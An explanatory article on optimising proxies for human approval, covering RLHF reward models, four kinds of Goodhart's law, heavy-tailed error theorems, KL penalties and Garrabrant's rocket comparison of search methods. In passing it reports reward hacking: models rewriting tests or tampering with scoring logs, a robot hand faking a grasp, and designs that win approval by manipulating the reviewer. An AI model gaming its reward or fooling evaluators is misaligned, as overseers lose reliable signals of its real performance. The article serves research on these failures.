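# Optimising a proxy for human approval: unintended maxima and the choice of search method

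## What does it mean to optimise a proxy for human approval?

In machine learning, a proxy is a score that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. Human approval is a common proxy. People can often tell a good answer or plan from a bad one without being able to write down the rule they apply, so developers collect their judgements and have a computer search for outputs that people would approve of. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". He describes RLHF as one of three kinds of training that developers now apply after a model's first pass over large amounts of text, alongside imitation of worked examples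 and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

A search for the highest score can return something that scores well for a reason nobody intended. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the example of designing a rocket to ask whether this danger depends on the search method, and in particular whether climbing the proxy step by step is worse than sampling at random.

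### True value, proxy and the error between them

Suppose a company wants a rocket that reaches orbit, and a computer proposes designs. Each design is an option, meaning anything the search can choose. The company cares about a design's true value, V, which is how well the rocket would fly if someone built it. The company cannot build every design, so it scores each drawing with a proxy, U. The proxy might be a written specification, the verdict of an engineer who looks at the drawing, or a program that imitates the engineer. The proxy error is W = U − V, with both scores on a common scale. (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses V − U instead and calls it the proxy gap.) A design with a high U and a low V is an exploit. Overoptimisation is the stage of a search at which U still rises while V falls.

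When the proxy is a program that imitates the engineer, the error has two parts. Write A for the engineer's real approval:

$$W = (U - A) + (A - V)$$

The term U − A is a prediction error, as when the program expects the engineer to like a design that she would reject. The term A − V is a judgement error, as when she likes a design that would explode. More data about the engineer reduces the prediction error but not the judgement error, because even a perfect copy of her would approve every bad rocket that she would approve.

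Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) draw the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and they state that their experiments capture only the prediction error. Their example of a judgement error is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives a related warning about testing. If the same pool of people supplies the training labels and grades the finished model, good grades show that the model fits their ratings, but not whether those ratings capture what anyone cares about.

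### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a network that predicts which of two outputs a person will prefer. It learns from comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers typically take a language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into a probability:

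$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A comparison between two answers gives little information about why the annotator preferred one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label does not show whether the annotator chose it for the correct name, the greater length or the polite caveat,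 so a network could learn to reward any of them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this recipe to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To test how well the reward model predicted the preferences of new people, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the left-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people whose comparisons it had learned from. The first figure is not far below the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%. But the test used answers that language models produced in the ordinary way, so it doesn't show how reliable the reward model is on answers that a search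 has picked for their scores. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", and they decline to call the target "human values".

Besides human comparisons, Wang and colleagues list two other sources of a learned or programmed score in current use: an AI model that acts as judge, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code. A checker that tests only the final answer to a maths problem does not depend on anyone's taste, but it will pass a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

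### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The tendency of a proxy to fail under optimisation pressure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that this sentence covers at least four mechanisms.

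Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Whoever selects for a high U also selects for a high W, because both push the score up. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone, to take the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets a taller team than he needs and a worse one than he could have had. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the loss in a simple case. If V and W are independent and normally distributed, then

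$$E[V \mid U = u] = E[V] + (u - E[U])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(W)}$$

If V and the error have equal variances, a design that scores ten points above average is on average five points better than average. The design with the highest score is still the best bet. So if V starts to fall while U rises, either the error has a different distribution or another mechanism is at work.

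In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the options into a region where the old relation between proxy and value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so measured speed stops tracking storm damage. The relation may change in the extreme region, or it may always have been a simplification that fit only the ordinary cases. In Gao and colleagues' version for reward models, longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, so the model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the search then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

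Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a proxy changes or bypasses what connected it to the goal. A company that puts up many windmills wherever its model predicts strong wind will slow the wind there. Length can also fail as a proxy this way. If informative answers merely tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak for such strategies. Four years later, Wang and colleagues devoted a category of their survey to models that rewrite tests or tamper with the tools and logs that produce their scores.

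*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about. The division still matters for the choice of search method, because regressional and extremal failures can arise from selecting among unaltered options, whereas a causal failure requires an intervention. It is not obvious whether a search that alters a design to raise its score is selecting or intervening, and much of the disagreement over Garrabrant's question depends on something like this distinction.

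### Four ways to search

Every search starts from a base distribution, which is the distribution options come from before anyone selects for the proxy. For the rocket company, it is the distribution of designs that its design program produces by default. Undirected sampling means drawing from the base distribution without using the proxy to guide the draws.

Best-of-n draws n options independently, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. It only needs the proxy to rank the finished options, so an engineer could serve as the proxy, though slowly.

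Gradient ascent works on a single option. It computes the slope of the proxy with respect to every feature of the design, shifts the design a small step in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla U(x)$$

Here η is the step size. Unlike best-of-n, the method requires U to have a slope and the searcher to be able to compute it. A reward model usually meets both conditions, while a live engineer meets neither. The options must also vary continuously, as the length of a nozzle does but the words in a sentence do not. Gradient ascent is the purest case of local search, which improves an option by small steps and tends to stop at a peak near where it started. The set of starting points that lead to a given peak is that peak's basin.

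Evolutionary search keeps a population of options, scores them, and discards the weaker ones. It fills the next generation with altered copies of the survivors, often mixing features of two parents. Like best-of-n, it can work from scores alone, but it uses each generation's scores to guide what it tries next.

Reinforcement learning changes the system that generates the answers. This system, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer. In RLHF, the policy is the language model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The update follows the slope of the policy's own probabilities, so the proxy only has to supply scores. Each update also changes the distribution the policy samples from, so the policy can drift away from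 the kind of answer the reward model was trained on.

### Measuring how hard a search has pressed

To compare searches, researchers want a number for how far each has moved from the base distribution. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the base distribution and π is the distribution of what the search returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the search changes nothing. If the search returns only designs from a class that the base distribution produces once in a thousand draws, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty to limit overoptimisation.

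Alignment researchers also speak of bits of optimisation. Applying b bits means choosing the best of 2^b samples, so ten bits is the best of 1,024 and each further bit doubles the work. The two measures are close relatives. For best-of-n the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,024. The largest run by Gao and colleagues, with n = 60,000, comes to about 10 nats. A hundred bits would take some 10³⁰ samples, which nobody will ever draw, though a directed search might well reach options that rare.

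Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare search methods. A policy can increase its divergence greatly by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little divergence. They found that reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n to reach similar scores.

### Garrabrant's rocket

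Garrabrant compared two procedures. In procedure A, a company writes a specification, an AI system optimises designs against it, and a human looks at sampled designs until they approve one. In procedure B, the company first builds a very accurate model of that human. The AI system then optimises designs for both the specification and the modelled approval, and the human again looks at samples until they approve one.

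Procedure B worried him more, because the search might find a drawing that wins approval for some reason other than being a good rocket, for instance because it contains a message aimed at the reviewer. He considered it a milder failure if the drawing fooled only the model. The proxy error is then a prediction error, which the real engineer can catch in her final review by rejecting what the model of her accepted. Her review cannot catch an error in her own judgement, because the search has already optimised for the reaction on which the review depends. In procedure A, the search does not use her approval, so her review remains an independent test.

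The worry rested on a hunch that human approval tracks value well when people sample plans, even a great many, and badly when a local search has shaped the plans to win approval. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, strengthened this hunch. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, because procedure A needs an enormous number of samples if acceptable designs are very rare, and he might be failing to imagine what would turn up among them. Procedure A in its pure form is also somewhat artificial, since in practice an engineer who had rejected a dozen designs would rewrite the specification.

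The comparison also changes two things at once. Procedure B adds approval to the target and applies whatever search method the AI system uses to it. Either procedure could use random sampling or local search, so a bad result from procedure B would not by itself show which change caused it.

Garrabrant's question therefore extended beyond the rocket to optimisers in general. He often thought of optimisation as drawing samples and keeping the best, but suspected that this described most optimisers poorly. If sampling is a good model, what holds for best-of-n should also hold for gradient ascent, evolution and reinforcement learning, once we know how many bits of optimisation each applies. Otherwise, two searches could reach the same proxy score but very different true values. His proposed experiment would measure that difference.

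## Why do a proxy's highest scores so often belong to options nobody intended?

A rocket design can score highly because it is good, overrated, or both. Which is most common among the top-scoring designs depends on the distribution of the proxy error W, meaning how often large errors occur and whether they fall on good or bad designs. The average size of the error predicts this poorly.

### Normal errors, and the case for maximising fully

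When V and W are independent and normal with equal variances, the regressional formula of Gao and colleagues implies that a design's expected true value exceeds the average by half as much as its score does. If both means are zero, a design that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The split is even because of how quickly the normal distribution thins out. If both variances are 1, the density at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The joint density is then proportional to e⁻⁸ at V = 4 and W = 0, but to e⁻⁴ at V = 2 and W = 2, which is about 55 times larger. Extreme values are so rare that a score of 4 most often comes from moderate values of both V and W.

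Selecting on such a proxy is wasteful. About one design in 430 scores above 4, and a company that could measure V directly and kept the best one in 430 would get designs with a true value of at least 2.8. But the design with the highest score still has the highest expected true value, so the company would never gain by stopping at a lower score.

One reply to Garrabrant in 2019 argued that if a proxy equals the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should maximise it as hard as possible, because the highest scores tend to go to options with both high noise and high value. Another reply said that without useful knowledge about the error, the option with the highest score also has the highest expected value.

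Independence alone does not guarantee this. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition for a true value V that lies between fixed limits. If the error is independent of V and its density is log-concave (the logarithm of the density never curves upwards), a higher score never predicts a lower true value, whatever the distribution of V. Normal errors meet this condition. If the error's density is not log-concave, there is always some goal for which a higher score predicts a lower true value than a lower score does. The first reply also noted a weakness in its own assumption: a learned model is probably noisier on inputs unlike its training data, so the top scorers might rank highest mainly because of noise.

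### A rare large error

Now suppose that 999 designs in 1,000 have no error, and the remaining one has an error of W = 10, regardless of its quality. V is standard normal as before. The proxy looks excellent on a random sample of designs, with a correlation of 0.95 between score and true value. Selection gives the following results.

| Keep designs scoring above | Share of all designs kept | Share of kept designs with the error | Mean true value of kept designs |
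|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.103% | 97% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.100% | 99.97% | 0.0015 |

The best threshold is about 2.45, which keeps one design in 120 and gives a mean true value of 2.44. Above that threshold, the mean falls because overrated designs make up a growing share of those kept, although no individual design gets worse. Only one design in 3.5 million scores above 5 on merit, while one in 1,000 does so by mistake. The overrated designs are a random draw from the base distribution, with an average true value of zero, so strong selection undoes the whole gain.

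The variance of W here is only about 0.1. If W were normal with that variance, a design scoring 5 would have an expected true value of about 4.5. Two proxies whose errors have the same variance can therefore give their highest scores to designs with very different true values.

The decline is also temporary. In practice, a design scores above 12 only if it has the error and a true value above 2, because the chance of scoring that high on merit is negligible. The mean true value at that threshold is therefore back up to 2.37, although only one design in 44,000 passes. At this point, selection accurately separates the better overrated designs from the worse ones. This recovery depends on all errors being the same size. If a still larger and rarer error exists, designs that have it will make up most of those that pass at higher thresholds.

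### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. If a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a larger error is always possible and never rare enough to ignore.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why such errors behave differently from normally distributed ones. If the densities in the earlier comparison are instead proportional to e^(−√x), a score of 4 made up of 2 and 2 has a density proportional to e^(−2.83), while one made up of 4 and 0 has a density proportional to e⁻², which is larger. A high score therefore most often comes from one extreme component and one ordinary one. The exponential density e⁻ˣ is the boundary between the two cases, because it makes every split equally likely. If the error has the heavier tail, the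 extreme component is almost always the error.

They prove two limits, both for independent V and W, and both treating optimisation as keeping whatever scores above a threshold t.

- The expected true value of the kept options returns to the average of the base distribution, E[V], as t rises. This requires that V has a finite mean and that W is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. (When two independent subexponential errors add up to something huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.) The tail of V must also be lighter than that of W by more than a factor of t.
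- The expected true value grows without limit as t rises. This requires that the tail of W is lighter than every exponential, and that V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Thomas and Kwa call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because optimising so hard leaves one no better off than not optimising at all. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to average. With independence, the options above any threshold are on average at least as good as a random draw, however bad the tail. A random draw can still be a failure, though, in a field such as rocket design, where a random design does not fly.

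Between the two limits, selection can reach a plateau. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse an exponentially distributed error and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Past a certain score, further selection neither helps nor hurts, which they call the weak form of the law. In the strong form, which they derive for power-law errors with thicker tails than the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

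Gui and colleagues cover all three cases with one formula. For a V between fixed limits, the expected true value at extreme scores approaches

$$m(\lambda) = \frac{E[V e^{\lambda V}]}{E[e^{\lambda V}]}$$

where λ is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. For normal errors λ is infinite and the limit is the best possible value. For heavy tails λ is zero and the limit is the plain average. A Laplace error, which is exponential in both directions, has a finite λ equal to one over its scale. Suppose half of all answers are right, with V = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the error is Laplace with scale 1. Then m(1) is 0.73, so no amount of sampling will make the top-scoring answer right more than 73% of the time. Halving the error scale raises this ceiling to 88%.

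A team can't tell from tests at small n how far n can increase before the true value starts to fall. A team that has tested best-of-100, for example, knows little about best-of-10,000. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped family whose tails get lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, the true value peaked and fell before n reached 512, at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. They also prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the scores stays nearly invisible until n is around 1/δ.

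El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to how selective one can be when the error follows a power law. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, the guide is to keep at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the options. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is very cautious. In the rare-error example, the correlation was 0.95, so the guide would keep at least the top 32%, but selection went on helping down to the top 0.8%. The correlation alone is not enough to determine how far selection will keep helping.

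### KL penalties under heavy-tailed error

RLHF penalises KL divergence from the starting policy in the hope that a policy close to it will stay where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope fails if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. However high the target score and however small the allowed divergence, some policy reaches that score within that divergence.

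If the chance of a reward exceeding t is 1/t³, a policy that moves 1% of its outputs to options scoring above 1,000 raises its average score by about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that moves only one output in 100,000, to options scoring above a million, gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The gain per moved output grows in proportion to t, while the divergence per moved output grows only with the logarithm of how rare such outputs are. With an exponential tail, that logarithm grows as fast as t, so this approach no longer works.

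If the true value is light-tailed, a policy so close to the starting point cannot have improved much on it, so nearly all of those 15 points are error. The penalty works as hoped when V and W are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. In that case, the best policy reaches an ever higher true value as developers relax the penalty.

The first result establishes only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find them, and that with an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They think the danger is greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because making rare exploits more extreme is then the way to raise the score with the least added divergence. They support this with a toy model, not a proof.

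### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings had heavy tails.

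Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail of scores, so they also searched directly for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that output this string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points, but it would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats, which is further than best-of-60,000 does.

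This is decent evidence that those two models had no enormous exploits that incur little penalty, of the kind in the theorem. But it comes from only two models, neither of them large, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed score also does not strictly imply a light-tailed error, although one without the other would take a coincidence.

The finding is puzzling because harder optimisation should always help if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, but it did not always help in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges. As the search raised a smaller proxy's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and value are not independent, though they leave open the possibility that the OpenAI reward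 models in those experiments had heavier tails than the two they examined. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, a form of dependence between error and value.

### Errors that differ between good and bad options

When a proxy's error depends on the true value, V, light tails offer little protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the score is exact for every option with V above 1 or below −1. Options in between get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V, yet a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from an option in the middle range than from one whose V is above 6. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises, but it approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, because with normal errors the highest scores still tend to come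 from the better options in that range. Even so, the search never reaches the excellent options, although the proxy measures them perfectly.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal but their spread varies with the true value V, the expected V at extreme scores approaches the value where the errors have the widest spread. If the proxy is noisiest on bad options, strong selection returns bad options, and the result can be worse than a random draw. In simulations with the noise concentrated on low-value options, the true value of the selected option began to fall before n reached 512 in four of six settings, and in the worst of them it ended below random selection. In one of those four settings, the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83%, higher than the InstructGPT reward model's accuracy on labellers it wasn't trained on, so accuracy at this level doesn't rule the problem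 out.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, right answers win at small n and wrong answers at large n. The crossover comes at roughly

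$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2\,(\sigma_{\text{wrong}} - \sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

Suppose two proxies both score right answers 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 under the first proxy and 1.5 under the second, the crossover is near 3,000 samples for the first and near 7 for the second. Yet the two would seem almost interchangeable to anyone choosing between them on accuracy, because in head-to-head comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, the first picks the right answer 73% of the time and the second 71%.

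Even a small error can cause this problem if it affects how the proxy ranks the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers a proxy that ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the best few per cent. A policy trained on it looks acceptable while its divergence is small, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

When the error W depends on the true value V, the harm varies with the form of the dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if V and W are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, V keeps rising with the score even when V and W are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go mainly to options of low value. In that case the true value falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would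 suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has the same mean and variance for every option but the thickest tail for the worst ones. Optimising that proxy makes the expected true value fall without limit.

Gui and colleagues also checked how often these theoretical failures occur in practice, using public sets of 32 answers per question from four language models on five tasks, scored by a range of reward models. Failures in the tail were rare, and all were in code generation. But 32 answers reach only about the top 3% of the distribution, and by their own argument a pool of that size cannot rule out problems at higher scores.

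### Options unlike the training data

One source of large errors that depend on the option is unfamiliarity. A reward model's score for an answer unlike its training data is an extrapolation, and a search for high scores will favour the kinds of answer whose extrapolated scores are too high.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned during training to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy that developers then optimised against it exploited this. As with answer length, such a rule may well have looked accurate on the training comparisons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) formalises this situation by splitting the learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. It gives an example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward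 was predictive in training.

Gui and colleagues found some experimental evidence that unfamiliar input plays a role. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, then used a reward model called Tulu to score the same answers in different formats. When Tulu was given the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at best-of-64 and showed no reliable decline. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at best-of-256. The unusual format probably contributed more to this decline than the missing question did, because there was no reliable decline when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question. Giving Tulu only the answer caused no decline on a second, easier set of maths problems.

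The main objection to the heavy-tail theorems also concerns unfamiliar options. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post found it implausible to treat V and W as independent, because the usual worry about Goodhart's law is that a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances but not in unfamiliar ones. A smile normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of smiling mannequins. A clever judge normally forms a sound opinion of a research proposal, but perhaps not of one that contains superhuman manipulation. Such failures don't look like random noise. Thomas and Kwa had themselves conceded something similar. They expected ambitious plans to have larger effects and be harder to judge, so V and W would both vary more among them. They noted exceptions, such as formal proofs, which anyone can check however brilliant they are.

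The objection seems right, and it makes the situation look worse, because optimisation can do worse than a random draw when the errors are dependent, which is impossible when they are independent.

### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail on familiar options because it omits something. Suppose the rocket specification rewards thrust and payload but leaves out the heat shield. The rocket's total mass is limited, so every kilogram the search moves from the shield to the engines raises the score.

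Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them. The attributes compete for a shared resource. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

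Their illustration is a content platform whose true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus quality. Suppose the platform starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the true value peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5 and the proxy score is 10. If no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser continues until revenue and quality are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy score and the true value are then both 14.1, so while the proxy score rose by its last four points, the true value fell by about six. The proxy error at the end is zero because both of the attributes the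 proxy omits are zero.

The harm depends on the shared resource. If a heat shield had no mass and cost nothing, a search for thrust would gain nothing by removing it. The trade would also be harmless if the attributes were equally valuable and exchanged one for one, because the total would stay the same. To guarantee a loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require, loosely, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. They also require that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under those conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

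This argument does not depend on a probability distribution or a search method. It applies to any process that reaches the proxy's maximum, whether by gradient ascent or by an impossibly large number of random draws. But it does not establish how long that will take, and a search that stops early may leave the platform at 20.

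## What makes a maximum unstable or surprising, and why does that matter?

Discussions of exploits tend to call the worrying cases "unstable" or "surprising", but those two words cover three properties that can occur separately. An exploit can be rare, meaning that it doesn't appear among ordinary designs and turns up only when a search is run for high scores. It can be fragile, meaning that it loses its score after a small change to the design, such as a draughtsman moving one line. It can also depend on one particular version of the proxy. Rarity and fragility affect whether a company can notice an exploit before building it.

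### Three properties and a test for each

An option is rare if the base distribution seldom produces anything like it. The obvious test is to sample. If 10,000 ordinary draws contain no design of a certain kind, its share is probably below 3 in 10,000. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so rarity can also be measured without sampling. Kwa and colleagues used this to calculate the probability of a string that Llama would never produce in practice. Both tests require someone to know what to look for.

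When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible answer instead of sampling. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes using ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). This finds the highest-scoring answer, however rare it is. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible two-token answers, so the method is impractical beyond one token.

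A perturbation test checks whether a score is fragile to changes in the option by altering the option slightly, without changing its true value, and scoring it again. Rewording the answer to a sum or redrawing a rocket design in a different layout should make no difference. If the score collapses, it depended on something irrelevant. Changing one digit in the answer or removing one of the rocket's seals would not be a suitable test because it changes the true value. A good proxy should lower the answer's score sharply and give the rocket a worse score.

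*reWordBench* (2025) applies this test to reward models by changing their inputs in ways that preserve the meaning, or at least which of two answers is better. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance. Some of the benchmark's 28 transformations imitate everyday noise, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) cautions that these may not preserve meaning perfectly. No search had selected the answers for their scores, so the fragility isn't confined to maxima.

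A simple calculation shows how fragility and rarity are connected. Suppose a peak of the proxy has height h and the shape of a bell curve with width s in each of d features. If someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, the average score of an option that started at the top becomes

$$h\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

With ten features and noise as large as the spike is wide, a spike of height 10 drops to 0.31, while a hill of height 5 that is ten times as wide drops only to 4.76. The hill also takes up ten billion times as much space, so undirected sampling from an evenly spread base distribution will rarely land on the spike. But a peak's width is only loosely related to how often sampling finds that kind of peak, because a great many narrow spikes can together be common, and a broad hill can lie where the base distribution has no probability.

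Checking whether a maximum depends on one version of the proxy requires a different test, such as retraining the proxy or replacing the evaluator. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed that set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then used each copy to train five reward models with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

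The agreement weakened once the researchers selected for high scores. When one reward model chose the best of n answers, models from a different pretraining run gave that answer a markedly lower score. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Some of this is harmless, since models can disagree about which of several good answers is best, and any noisy model overrates the answer it ranks first. But reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one that chose the answer also overrated it, so retraining only the last stage is too weak a test. The gap persisted in models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, though all of these are small by 2026 standards.

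A retraining test can detect only prediction errors, because every accurate model of the engineer reproduces her errors of judgement. To detect her errors, the company needs a test flight or an evaluator who makes different mistakes.

### Why tests and foresight miss them

Developers usually check a proxy on options drawn from the base distribution. If one design in a million belongs to an overrated class, a test on 10,000 designs will miss the class 99 times in 100, and the proxy could be right about every other design. The search is then the first process to examine that class, which it reaches because the scores there are high. Perturbing or rescoring an option can reveal that it is overrated, but only after someone has found it.

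*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that without a mathematical description of the gap between an objective and the developer's intent, nobody can tell whether the gap is harmless or will cause failure under strong optimisation. This seems too pessimistic about options a search has already found, since the tests above give some information about them, but it is hard to dispute for options nobody has seen yet.

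A designer who can't test everything may instead try to think through what the search will do. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article from a former online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes how this goes wrong. The designer considers a set of options Π_N and finds that π₁ has the highest expected score. Since π₁ is also good, the designer concludes that maximising the score is safe. But the search covers a larger set, Π_M, whose best-scoring option is π₀:

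$$\pi_1=\underset{\pi\in\Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;E[U\mid\pi],\qquad \pi_0=\underset{\pi\in\Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;E[U\mid\pi],\qquad E[V\mid\pi_0]\ll E[V\mid\pi_1]$$

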